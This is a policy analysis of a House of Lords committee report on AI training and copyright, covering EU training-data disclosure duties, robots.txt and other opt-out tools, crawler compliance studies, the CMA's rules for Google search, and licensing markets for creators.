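Article 53 of the AI Act places two copyright duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other businesses often build into their products. The companies must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining, and they must publish the summary of training content. They can also sign the voluntary code of practice, which contains the confidential documentation form. Alina Trapova told the committee that she had been "very sceptical" of a voluntary code, but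 that companies seemed to be following it because those that signed were presumed to have complied with Article 53.

The duty to publish summaries began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission will not audit the content of training data but can act on complaints, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

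For most of the first year, the largest developers ignored the duty. Blankvoort and two colleagues searched exhaustively and found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none by March, according to Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026).

That changed around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab, the research group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort works, had found 39 summaries by 7 August. Its latest count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80, with 46 models apparently still lacking one. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have now published summaries for some of their models.

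The summaries were often poor. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that its researchers had found some only by accident, on pages separate from the model's other documentation. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but did not identify the version, so a rightsholder could not check whether a page was in it. Some used phrases such as "may use", which left it unclear whether they had taken the steps they described.

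The AI Accountability Lab also grades the summaries, and its *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives 27 of the 64 graded summaries a D+ or worse for usefulness. The photographer would be most interested in what image generators disclose about scraped data. For the usefulness of that disclosure, Adobe Firefly's summary scored 100 out of 100 and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 summary scored 39, while the summaries for OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0, Meta's Muse Image and Midjourney's models each scored 24.

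These grades are the researchers' judgements, based on their reading of the Act, and a regulator might accept less. A good grade also does not prove that a summary is true. But anyone can check the lab's main complaints, which are about missing information such as the names of websites.

The highest grades went to developers much smaller than OpenAI or Google, including the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which built the AI model Apertus. This is evidence against the claim that only large companies can afford to disclose their training data. However, Apertus uses only publicly available data, which is easier to describe than a private collection, and the EU summary requires much less information than the ten-point model.

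Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Two days after the requests, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that EU officials had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, including companies that had not published a training data summary or had not answered informal enquiries. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine. As of early December, no company appears to have been fined for a missing or inadequate summary.

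### Models trained abroad

Large generative models are not usually trained in the UK, so a disclosure duty limited to UK training would achieve very little. Matthew Sinclair of the CCIA told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that "no one is filling out our transparency forms" because nobody was training models in the UK. Antony Walker of techUK said that if a company had to reveal how it built a model in the UK but not in the United States, its lawyers would tell it to train in the United States.

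The British Copyright Council and the Copyright Licensing Agency wanted to apply the duty to any AI system on the UK market, wherever the developer had trained it. Meredith compared this to physical goods, which must meet British standards however they were made. A developer could then not avoid the duty by training abroad unless it also stopped offering the model in the UK. The EU takes the same approach, and the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais has likened it to product safety law.

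Other scholars doubt that copyright, which is territorial, can reach so far. Adam Buick points out that if a developer does all its copying and training in a country where this is legal, it infringes no copyright there or in the EU, even if it later sells the model to Europeans. He thinks this could leave EU developers with stricter obligations than their foreign competitors. The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU, but treats the questions on training as hypothetical and some of its views on them as provisional.

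This is a much bigger problem for a rule that foreign training must respect British copyright than for a duty to disclose. Parliament can make a company publish information as a condition of selling a product in the UK without deciding whether the company's training abroad infringed copyright. American developers have published summaries under the EU's rules, though the AI Accountability Lab had found only one from a Chinese company by 7 August. Disclosure would not give the photographer a British claim, but she might be able to use the information to sue in the United States, where fair use could be a defence, or to negotiate a licence for future models.

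Two of the other remedies put to the committee aim to change how developers train, as well as what they disclose. Meredith suggested that the government make compliance with UK copyright law a "key factor" when it buys AI systems. This would not need new legislation, but would influence only companies that wanted public contracts. Trapova suggested using unfair competition law. If a company trained a model abroad on unlicensed work, in ways that would infringe copyright in the UK, and then sold it in the UK, it could be treated as having an unfair advantage over competitors that had paid for licences. That would address the injustice more directly, but Trapova called it "ambitious" because the UK has always resisted a general law of unfair competition.

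The risk with a condition of sale is that developers will keep their models out of the country. Meta warned that burdensome requirements that did not protect trade secrets would discourage companies from releasing models. Guy Gadney of Charismatic.ai, which makes AI tools for creative work, said that foreign companies already get some leading models weeks before British companies do, and that even two weeks was long enough to gain an advantage. Newton-Rex was less concerned. He said he was happy to deter an AI company from coming to Britain if it had "stolen half the world's work".

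The EU's experience suggests that a modest disclosure duty will not keep developers away, since OpenAI has published a training data summary for GPT-6 Astra, one of its most advanced models. It is weak evidence of how developers would respond to the more detailed duty the committee wanted. The UK is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by staying out.

In paragraph 126 the committee concluded that the disclosure duty should "in principle" apply to every model on the UK market. It asked the government to consider using procurement and regulation to support compliance, and to give developers as little reason as possible to move training abroad or withhold models. These aims conflict if public reports must be very detailed, because developers are often least willing to publish the details that help rightsholders most. Confidential disclosure to a regulator could ease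 the conflict, but only if developers trusted the regulator to protect their secrets and rightsholders, such as photographers, could still find out whether their work had been used.

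## Opt-out tools and the rejection of an opt-out exception

In chapter 4 of its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found the tools for opting out inadequate and rejected Option 3, the opt-out exception that ministers proposed in 2024. The exception depended on copyright owners being able to refuse copying in advance. They have to do so in a form that software can read, because a crawler can visit millions of web pages without a person looking at any of them.

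### Rules for a website

The main tool is the Robots Exclusion Protocol, which dates from 1994. A site owner puts a text file called robots.txt at the top level of the website and lists which crawlers may visit which pages. The photographer who wants to know whether a developer copied her picture could use this file to admit Googlebot, Google's search crawler, and refuse GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data:

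```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for every page on the site. A crawler the file does not name may go anywhere, so the photographer has to know the name of each one she wants to refuse. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, studied 24 names connected with AI. OpenAI had three: GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for its search engine, and ChatGPT-User for fetching pages when a user asks a question. She could refuse every crawler the file does not name, but this would also shut out any search engine she forgot to include.

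Site owners can use robots.txt to control access to a page, but not how the content is used afterwards. The Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) covers that use. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops technical standards for the web, designed it to support the EU's opt-out. A publisher attaches a "tdm-reservation" signal to all or part of a site and can link it to licensing terms. Search engines can still index the pages, but developers that check for the signal learn that the owner has reserved the right to mine them. Neither tool stops a crawler that ignores it.

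### Information in a file

Other tools work on individual files. The best known is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which lets creators embed signed metadata, called "content credentials", in a picture, video or recording. The metadata records where the file came from, who made it and what has happened to it since, and can include a basic opt-out from AI training.

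Many platforms strip out metadata when they convert or resize a file. John Collomosse, a professor of computer vision at the University of Surrey, told the committee about two ways to recover it. One is a watermark, an invisible identifier that software embeds in the picture. The other is a fingerprint, a distinctive signature that software calculates from the picture without altering it. A developer with a stripped copy could look up either one in a registry that stores the original metadata and recover the photographer's name and opt-out. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said that members of a government working group had called for a "triple-lock" of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints.

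These methods work less well for writing. OpenAI told the committee that plain text has no universal file format and watermark detectors for text can produce many false positives and false negatives. Microsoft said provenance data does not reliably survive the routine reuse of software code. Novelists and newspapers would therefore have to rely mostly on website rules.

### One photograph on two websites

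Suppose the photographer uses all five tools, and a travel blogger then reposts her picture without asking.

| Tool | On the photographer's site | On the travel blog |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Refuses GPTBot | Only the blogger's file applies, and it admits GPTBot |
| TDMRep | Reserves mining rights | No reservation unless the blogger makes one |
| C2PA metadata | Includes her name and refusal | Lost when the blog's software resizes the picture |
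| Watermark | Holds a hidden identifier | May survive, but a developer has to look for it |
| Fingerprint | Matches her entry in a registry | May still match, but a developer has to check the registry |

If an artist's website blocks GPTBot but a blog that has copied a picture from it does not, GPTBot could obey both sites' robots.txt files and still take the picture from the blog. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained told the committee that many creators' works appear online mainly as copies on platforms whose robots.txt files they do not control. Tom Kiehl of UK Music said that a song uploaded to one service soon appears on others in many formats.

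Oliver Ilott, a senior government official responsible for AI, described a similar problem using the example of a blog post that reviews a novel. The post contains both the blogger's own words and quotations from the novel, but the site's metadata does not show that they have different owners. If the novelist has opted out elsewhere, a developer may be unable to tell that the opt-out covers part of the post.

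OpenAI objected that new standards do not protect copies already in circulation. That is true of metadata and watermarks, which someone has to add to each file. But a photographer could register a fingerprint of a picture she published ten years ago, and software could match it to old copies. However, there is no registry that all developers consult, and no law that requires them to.

### Whether crawlers obey

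Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance on a busy website at their university, Duke. They used four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, starting with the site's usual permissive file, and measured how closely each crawler followed the rules. Average compliance was 62% when they asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, 31% when they restricted most crawlers to one part of the site, and 26% when they refused most crawlers. The 62% overstates the effect of the request, because many crawlers were already waiting 30 seconds between pages.

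The 26% figure is a poor guide to AI companies' behaviour, since it includes search engines, link-preview tools and general-purpose scraping software. Among crawlers that collect AI training data, compliance with the complete refusal was 77%. The crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic scored 100%, while PerplexityBot scored 20% and Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, scored 3%. OpenAI's GPTBot scored only about 30% when the file admitted it to part of the site, which matters to a newspaper that wants to offer developers only some of its pages.

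Liu and colleagues also found that most large AI companies' crawlers obeyed robots.txt on their test sites and that ByteDance's did not. Both studies identified crawlers by their declared names, so a company can appear less compliant than it is if an impostor uses its name, or more compliant if it hides its crawler's identity. In August 2025, the internet services company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to enter sites that had refused it access. Perplexity disputed this.

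Changes to robots.txt may not take effect immediately either. Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week.

### Google's single crawler

A site owner can use robots.txt to allow search but refuse AI only if a company uses a different crawler for each. Google uses Googlebot both to build its search index and to collect pages for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and AI Mode, its conversational search. A newspaper that blocks Googlebot to keep its articles out of the summaries also disappears from ordinary search. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association told the committee that Google used its dominance in search to force publishers to give it access for AI.

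Cloudflare told the committee that about 8% of publishers fully block Google's crawler, while 78% block ChatGPT's equivalent and 80% block Anthropic's. It attributed the difference to publishers' dependence on Google for visitors. Cloudflare sells tools for managing crawlers, so it would benefit if publishers could block or charge Google's AI crawler separately. Its figures are good evidence that publishers need search traffic, but they do not show how many would refuse Google's AI features if they could do so and still appear in its search results.

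Google responded with Google-Extended, which it introduced in 2023. It is a name that site owners can block in robots.txt, not a separate crawler. If they do, Googlebot still copies the page for search, but Google promises not to use the copy to train its Gemini models or for "grounding", its term for basing an AI answer on retrieved pages, in products outside search. Blocking Google-Extended does not affect a site's search ranking. But it did not let publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, which are part of search and were the publishers' main complaint. Publishers also cannot confirm from their own visitor records that Google is keeping its promise, because the same crawler visits either way.

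### What the competition regulator required

In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allowed the regulator to set rules for Google's conduct. The CMA proposed new controls for publishers in January 2026. The committee welcomed these controls, provided that publishers could decide separately about search, AI training and grounding.

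The regulator imposed its final rules on 3 June. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must:

- Let publishers withhold content collected for search from the training and grounding of its AI, both in search and in other products.
- Not lower their ordinary search rankings for doing so.
- Give them detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features.
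- Take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately in search, and give users a clear way to reach it.

"Publisher" here means anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rules cover the photographer as well as newspapers.

Many publishers had wanted Google to use separate crawlers. The CMA judged that better controls would be about as effective, and that a second crawler covering the whole web would cost much more. It also pointed out that Google could still move content between systems internally, so someone would have to monitor it in either case. This is a good answer to worries about cheating, but a weaker one to publishers who wanted to use outside tools to charge for AI access, which would be easier with a separate AI crawler.

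The committee got only part of what it wanted. Publishers can now make separate choices about ordinary search and AI, but the CMA did not require separate choices about training and grounding, or about AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google had argued that, given separate choices about training and grounding, publishers might accept grounding to keep their traffic but refuse the training that makes the products possible. Google also does not have to remove content already in its models, and it can still use content that publishers have withheld if it finds that content in open datasets.

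Google began testing an opt-out switch with some British sites in June and made it available worldwide on 31 August, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported. Sites are included by default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. A site that opts out receives no visitors from Google's AI search features. AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. A regional newspaper that opts out can keep its place in ordinary results, but a reader searching for news of a flood may first see a summary that draws on and links to a competitor's reporting.

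Some publishers may not be free to choose. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in July that new deals with Google prevented publishers from opting out. The performance report that Google released with the switch showed how often pages appeared in AI features but not how many people clicked on them. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported in November that some publishers wanted the click figures before testing the opt-out.

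Google had to supply the opt-out tool by 3 December 2026, when most of the rules came into force. It has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI search answers. The rules do not make Google pay for content. According to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), the regulator planned in January to wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for publishers. In June it said it would bring that work forward if necessary.

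### The argument over option 3

Developers had a reasonable case for an exception with an opt-out. There is no copyright register, so a developer cannot ask the owner of every web page for permission. Many owners may not mind developers using their work, and an opt-out allows that use while letting owners who object refuse and ask for payment. OpenAI, Google and Meta described robots.txt and TDMRep as simple, scalable and widely adopted. The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz also supported some form of broad commercial exception.

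The Swiss model Apertus's developers honoured opt-outs by removing training data from websites that had refused AI crawlers, even if the refusal came after the data was collected. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee praised Apertus for its openness but considered this kind of opt-out unsuitable for British law.

The committee gives its reasons for rejecting option 3 in paragraphs 166 to 177, beginning with the EU's opt-out, the model for option 3. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition said the EU system had "failed to support a strong licensing market". The Copyright Licensing Agency said that owners had no standard way to opt out, and could not be sure that developers would comply or see how developers were using their works. OpenAI agreed that the lack of clear standards made it hard to tell which works were off-limits. This was a significant admission from a company that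 supported a commercial exception, although the same point could be used to argue for having no opt-out.

The committee concluded that the EU's rules had given rightsholders no reliable control over their works and had not produced a robust licensing market. It had good evidence for the first conclusion, because rightsholders and a leading developer described the same defects. The second is less certain, because the committee gave no figures for licensing in the EU and could not know how much there would have been without the opt-out exception. Britain's market in AI licences was also only beginning to emerge, even though Britain had no such exception.

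Low awareness was another objection. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre told the committee that very few people knew about the existing tools. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After learning about it, many wanted to use it against AI crawlers, but most did not trust AI companies to comply. Better publicity would raise awareness, but it would not give artists control over the websites that host their work.

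The Society of Authors thought it "entirely unreasonable" to expect individuals to keep track of their work across so many formats. A large publisher can employ someone to update its robots.txt file and look for copies, but a novelist would have to do this herself and would lose her right to refuse wherever she failed. The committee agreed that the burden on individual creators was unreasonable.

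Ministers had largely accepted these points by the time they gave evidence. Nandy told the committee that the opt-out raised problems that the government had not anticipated or fully understood before its consultation and did not know how to overcome. She said the government "does not have a workable opt-out proposal on the table".

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted a firmer commitment because a proposal no longer under consideration could be revived. It asked ministers to follow Australia, whose government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025 and asked an expert group to look at licensing. The committee's request was narrower because it concerned only an exception with an opt-out. Australia's announcement is a useful precedent for ending uncertainty about government policy, but it did not itself create a licensing system.

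### The same tools in a licensing system

The committee called the available tools "fragmented" and "poorly understood", but in paragraph 186 it described machine-readable reservations as "an essential component of any sustainable licensing regime". It hoped that better versions would give owners detailed control and help developers assemble large datasets lawfully.

Some of these systems already exist. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an open standard, lets an owner add licensing terms to robots.txt for a whole site or individual files. These terms can specify what a crawler's operator may do and on what conditions, rather than only allowing or refusing access. But RSL still relies on the operator to respect the terms.

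Cloudflare's tools offer more protection because its network sits between a website and its visitors and can block requests for pages. Cloudflare is also testing "pay per crawl", which lets a publisher charge an AI company each time its crawler requests content. Liu and colleagues found that active blocking was stronger than robots.txt, but that the blocking services missed some AI crawlers and could not prevent training by Google or Meta.

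Charging for access does not give owners a share of the revenue later made from a model. ProRata.ai, which runs a search engine on licensed publications, measures how much each source contributes to an answer and divides the revenue accordingly. Its co-founder Eugene Huang told the committee that the technology works today, but on a much smaller scale than the largest AI companies would need.

The committee could reject an opt-out exception and still rely on similar tools for licensing without contradicting itself, because a missing signal disadvantages the rights holder under an opt-out but the developer under licensing. If a developer finds the blogger's copy of the photograph without any metadata, option 3 might let it use the picture, since it can see no reservation of rights. In a licensing-first system, the developer could not use the picture because it has no licence.

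That burden on developers is real, and the committee said little about it. The author of an old forum post, for example, may be impossible to trace but have no objection to its use. Requiring permission then stops developers from using the post, which benefits nobody. An opt-out works best when most owners do not mind and the rest can object easily. The committee had strong evidence that objecting is not easy, but neither its inquiry nor the government's consultation could show how many owners of ordinary web pages mind.

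Most of the committee's objections are therefore to today's tools. Shared standards, a registry and a legal duty to check it would address many of them, and would weaken the case for ruling out an opt-out permanently. The remaining objection is to the default, because however good the tools became, an illustrator who had never heard of them would lose control of her work. Requiring developers to get permission first, as the committee favours, would protect her, but that requirement rests on a principle about who should have to act, which the defects of robots.txt do not prove.

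Licensing would not solve the problem of unequal bargaining power either. In their response to the CMA's consultation, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued that EU copyright law had given publishers a right to refuse or charge Google, but that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined that right. A British newspaper with a clear right to refuse would face the same difficulty if it depended on visitors from Google.

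## Licensing and UK-built models

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee proposed a market in which AI developers buy permission to use creative work, instead of a copyright exception. In Chapter 5 of its report, from paragraph 205, the committee asked the government to create the right conditions for that market and leave most of the dealmaking to industry. It wanted small AI firms and individual creators to be able to take part, because most deals so far have been between large companies.

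### What a licence permits

A copyright licence permits specific uses that would otherwise infringe copyright. If the regional newspaper licensed its archive for training but not for RAG, a developer could train a model on twenty years of flood reports but not fetch this morning's report to answer a user's question.

In a direct deal, one owner and one user negotiate their own terms. A collective management organisation (CMO) licenses the works of many owners who have authorised it, often for a single "blanket" fee, and divides the money among them. A direct deal suits a publisher with a million articles, but a photographer with a few thousand pictures might spend more negotiating one than she would earn from it.

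Reema Selhi of DACS told the committee that many announced licences are really "content deals", in which the developer pays for access to images and their metadata. She said this was not the same as a copyright licence that benefits rightsholders.

### What developers are buying

CREATe, the Glasgow research centre, had recorded 120 agreements worldwide between rightsholders and AI developers by December 2025. Other counts vary, probably because they define a deal differently. Research for the BPI, the British record industry's trade body, found 274 by early 2026, according to Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries*. Rob Kelly, who writes a newsletter on the subject, had logged 91 public deals by June 2026 (*AI Content Licensing Deals*, Media and the Machine, 2026). He quotes a former Meta dealmaker's guess, which nobody outside the companies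 can check, that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. That would mean at least 4,500 deals.

Two of the best-known deals are in music. Universal Music Group reached an agreement with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music Group reached one with Suno a month later. Both AI companies generate songs on request, and both record companies had sued them for infringement in 2024. The law firm CMS suggests that such deals may let owners choose which works to include and withdraw them later. But a song can have several owners, and a deal with a record company does not necessarily include the composer. GEMA, the German composers' society, won its case against Suno in Munich despite Suno's agreement with Warner.

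News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth $250 million over five years, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), an interview with Kelly. He thinks the income is almost pure profit because the publisher has already paid for the journalism.

Few developers pay for content on the open web. Roxanne Carter of Google told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the company did not believe it should license freely available web content for training, but she saw a market developing for archives, specialised datasets and content whose owners had opted out. Crawlers cannot collect archives that are offline or behind a paywall, and scraped text is often inaccurate. Fine-tuning requires good examples and RAG requires current material, and the committee concluded that most deals to date appeared to be for these two uses.

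Kelly's figures partly support this. He found that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but by September 2026 training was the emphasis in only 40 to 50% of deals. Some of the apparent fall may come from the change of measure, since a deal can include training without emphasising it. Contracts also differ. Digiday reported that the Washington Post's 2025 deal lets ChatGPT display summaries, quotes and links, with no mention of training, whereas the New York Times' deal with Amazon covers both display and training.

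Some newer schemes pay publishers according to how their content is used. In September 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported that Google had been quietly expanding one. Two months later, Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which licenses publishers' content for AI search, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). The collective's payments depend on how much of the content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. The regional newspaper might therefore earn less when an AI system only checks the river's height against its article than when it displays the article and names the newspaper.

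Signing up does not guarantee income. ProRata.ai, which promises publishers a share of its search engine's revenue, had signed more than 500 of them by June 2025, but as far as Kelly knew in September 2026, it had not yet paid them. He also said medium-sized publishers are in a difficult position, because they lack the lawyers of the large ones and have more to lose than small ones that mainly want readers to find them. Some publishers are now trying to agree common standards for AI deals through a coalition called SPUR, which the New York Times joined in October (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

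### Britain's collective licences

The committee thought CMOs had "a key part to play" in opening the market to smaller rightsholders and developers. For published text, the main British one is the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which now has three kinds of AI-related licence:

- A licence for commercial text and data mining, launched in 2024.
- Permission for staff to use published works as prompts in generative AI tools. The CLA added this to new and renewed licences for businesses and public bodies from 1 May 2025, with restrictions on what they may do with the output, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025).
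- A Generative AI Training Licence for text, which covers training, fine-tuning and RAG.

The CLA was still preparing the training licence when it gave evidence to the committee, and has since launched it. ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025) says it is meant for rightsholders who cannot negotiate directly. Publishers have to opt in, and they choose which works to offer and for which of the three uses. The works then go into a repository from which AI companies can license them for a fee, according to Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*. Publishers can still make direct deals.

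The CLA also offers developers an indemnity against third-party infringement claims, according to its *AI Training Licensing for Businesses*. This is valuable to a small company that cannot investigate who owns every chapter and quotation in a collection. The CLA does not advertise a price and invites companies to enquire about terms.

In a DACS survey, 84% of artists who responded said they would license their work for AI training if they were paid. About 81% of the writers in a survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society would welcome a collective licence, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. Both groups answered before anyone had offered them a price, so some might refuse once they saw it. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers said the main obstacle was that "big tech will not come to the table". Vinous Ali of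 the Startup Coalition complained that some smaller rightsholders refused to deal with start-ups because they were waiting for an offer from a larger company.

### Whether an exception would increase licensing

Technology companies argued that a commercial exception would lead to more licensing in the UK. They said it would make clear when a developer needed a licence and would bring more training to Britain. The creative industries predicted the opposite. The British Copyright Council said that even the possibility of an exception gave developers a reason to put off deals.

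In paragraph 212, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee sided with the creative industries. It noted that developers were already buying paywalled and archived content, which in its view would fall outside a broad copyright exception. An exception would therefore "only formalise the position that many AI developers have taken to date" of paying for restricted material and using the rest without payment.

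The committee's conclusion is sound, but this reasoning understates how much an exception could damage licensing. An exception that depends on lawful access can cover paywalled content. Under both of the government's proposals, a developer with a subscription could have mined a newspaper's articles without paying extra, although option 3 would have let the newspaper prevent this by reserving its rights. An exception could therefore have lowered the price of archives that developers now pay for.

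British publishers also probably do not need developers to train in Britain, because an American company may want a British archive wherever its servers are. Reach, which owns the Daily Mirror, became one of Google's AI news partners in 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*).

Other countries' experience does not settle the dispute. In the EU, which has a copyright exception with an opt-out, collective management organisations seldom licensed works for AI training, largely because developers avoided negotiations, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI training and copyright* (2025). But Britain had no collective training licence at the time either, even though it had no such exception. Antony Walker of techUK told the committee that most announced deals were between American firms. American developers can argue that training is fair use, but they face large claims for damages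 if a court disagrees. The threat of an expensive lawsuit may therefore encourage licensing more than a clear rule that few owners can afford to enforce. That fits the committee's view that licensing needs disclosure and enforcement as well as a decision against an exception.

### The cost of licensing at web scale

A stronger objection is that nobody can license enough material to train a large general-purpose model. Microsoft told the committee that high-performing models learn from the equivalent of tens of billions of news articles, and that nobody actively manages the rights in most copyright material. techUK said that negotiating deals one by one "is not scalable". Biga's Meta-funded policy brief *The Battle for Data* (2026) describes having to license every piece of content as a major barrier. Biga accepts that no rule can give both the easiest access to developers and the largest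 payments to owners, and prefers an opt-out.

If a developer needed 20 billion articles, licensing them at a penny each would cost £200 million, which the largest AI companies could pay but a British start-up could not. At £1 each, they would cost £20 billion. These prices are invented and leave out the cost of finding the owners, which for an old forum post could be more than a penny. A collective licence would reduce that cost for books and newspapers, but a voluntary scheme covers only the works of owners who have joined.

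Licensing could also strengthen the largest companies. techUK said that smaller developers could not meet the demands of big content owners, while AI companies often overlooked owners with small collections. A copyright exception would spare start-ups the fees, but at the expense of the creators whose work they used.

The committee said Britain should not expect to compete mainly in large general models. Ali told it that systems built for particular tasks were "where the UK might win in the AI race". These systems need less data, but of higher quality. A company making a tool for solicitors, for example, could license a few thousand legal textbooks through the CLA.

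This answers the objection for the solicitors' tool, but not for the general model it is built on. A company that fine-tunes a model usually starts with one that someone else trained, often abroad and on unlicensed web text. The textbook publishers would be paid, but not the owners of that web text. A licensing-first rule for British developers could therefore work in specialised markets and still leave most of the original copying unpaid for. The committee did not show how anyone could license all of a general model's training data.

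### How a fee reaches a creator

A licence fee goes first to whoever controls the rights, who may not be the creator. The Society of Authors told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that some authors had been included in AI deals without being told who was using their work or how. It argued that AI training rights are new rights that belong to authors unless they have granted them, and that a publisher should keep only a share similar to an agent's commission.

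The following figures are purely illustrative. A developer pays £100,000 for a collective licence covering 1,000 books, which is £100 a book. The CMO keeps 10% for its costs. The author's income then depends on her agreement with the publisher:

| Share of £100 per book | Equal split | Publisher takes 15% commission | Author has signed away all rights and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMO | £10 | £10 | £10 |
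| Publisher | £45 | £13.50 | £90 |
| Author | £45 | £76.50 | £0 |

Even £76.50 is only about 1% of the £7,000 that the median author earns from book sales. If the same fee covered 10,000 books, the author would get £7.65. The total fee and the number of works it covers can matter as much as the percentage. It can matter just as much whether the developer pays once or every year, and whether co-authors share the payment. The University of Sheffield's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (genAI) and your rights as an academic author* advises authors to check both of these terms.

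Directors UK and the British Equity Collecting Society, the collective management organisations (CMOs) for directors and audiovisual performers, said that their members often have to assign all their exclusive rights to a film or television producer. They proposed an "unwaivable right to equitable remuneration", meaning a right to fair payment that a creator cannot sign away. AI developers would pay a CMO, which would pay creators directly, regardless of their contracts with producers. The Independent Society of Musicians wanted minimum rates for training and a right for creators to audit how companies had used their work and calculated their royalties.

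In paragraph 228 the committee asked the government to explore the unwaivable right for training and, where appropriate, for AI output. The right would help the author in the last column more than a larger market would. It might not increase developers' total spending, though, since a developer that owed creators a separate payment could offer producers and publishers less. The committee did not suggest a rate.

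### The Creative Content Exchange

In June 2025 the government announced the Creative Content Exchange, which it described as a "trusted marketplace" for digitised cultural and creative material. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the committee that it was a way to help bring about a solution, but not a complete solution.

Meta welcomed the plan. The Independent Society of Musicians thought the exchange could be useful if it worked with existing collective management organisations and had strong auditing. Creative organisations agreed that it must not displace the licences they already sold. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained called it "a solution in search of a problem". He feared that ministers would later legalise unlicensed training and cite the exchange as proof that they supported licensing. The committee welcomed the pilot but asked the government not to rely on a single marketplace.

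The exchange is still an experiment. The contract notice, published by Find a Tender (2026) on 4 February, describes a "small, closed pilot" to test the idea. Pinsent Masons reported that it would last 12 months, with a review halfway through. According to the Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026), the government named 12 cultural organisations for the pilot, including the Natural History Museum, which hosts the pilot team. In July 2026, UKRI's *Creative Content Exchange* said that the team was still developing the platform with a growing group of organisations, and that the marketplace should support itself financially by 2030.

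An official told Pinsent Masons that the exchange could eventually give smaller providers and individuals a way into the market. A pilot that starts with museums and archives is a poor test of this. A museum that photographed its own fossils can license the pictures itself, whereas a song may need permission from its composer, publisher, performers and record label. The pilot can show whether AI companies will buy cultural material through a shared platform, but it will provide little evidence of whether a freelance photographer could make a living from one.

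### Sovereign models

The committee's other proposal was to support AI that British institutions develop and govern. The government had already set up a Sovereign AI Unit and planned £2 billion of investment. It defines sovereign AI as the UK's ability "to access, influence or control" critical capabilities. Access to an American company's model might satisfy that definition, but the committee wanted more than access. In paragraph 135, it asked the government to give priority to domestically governed models with clear information about their training data. It also said the government must make clear that rightsholders will be paid when their protected work is used in such a model and no copyright exception applies.

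Guy Gadney of Charismatic.ai told the committee that Britain should support open or sovereign models trained on properly sourced and paid-for material. He accepted that these models might not match the largest commercial systems at first.

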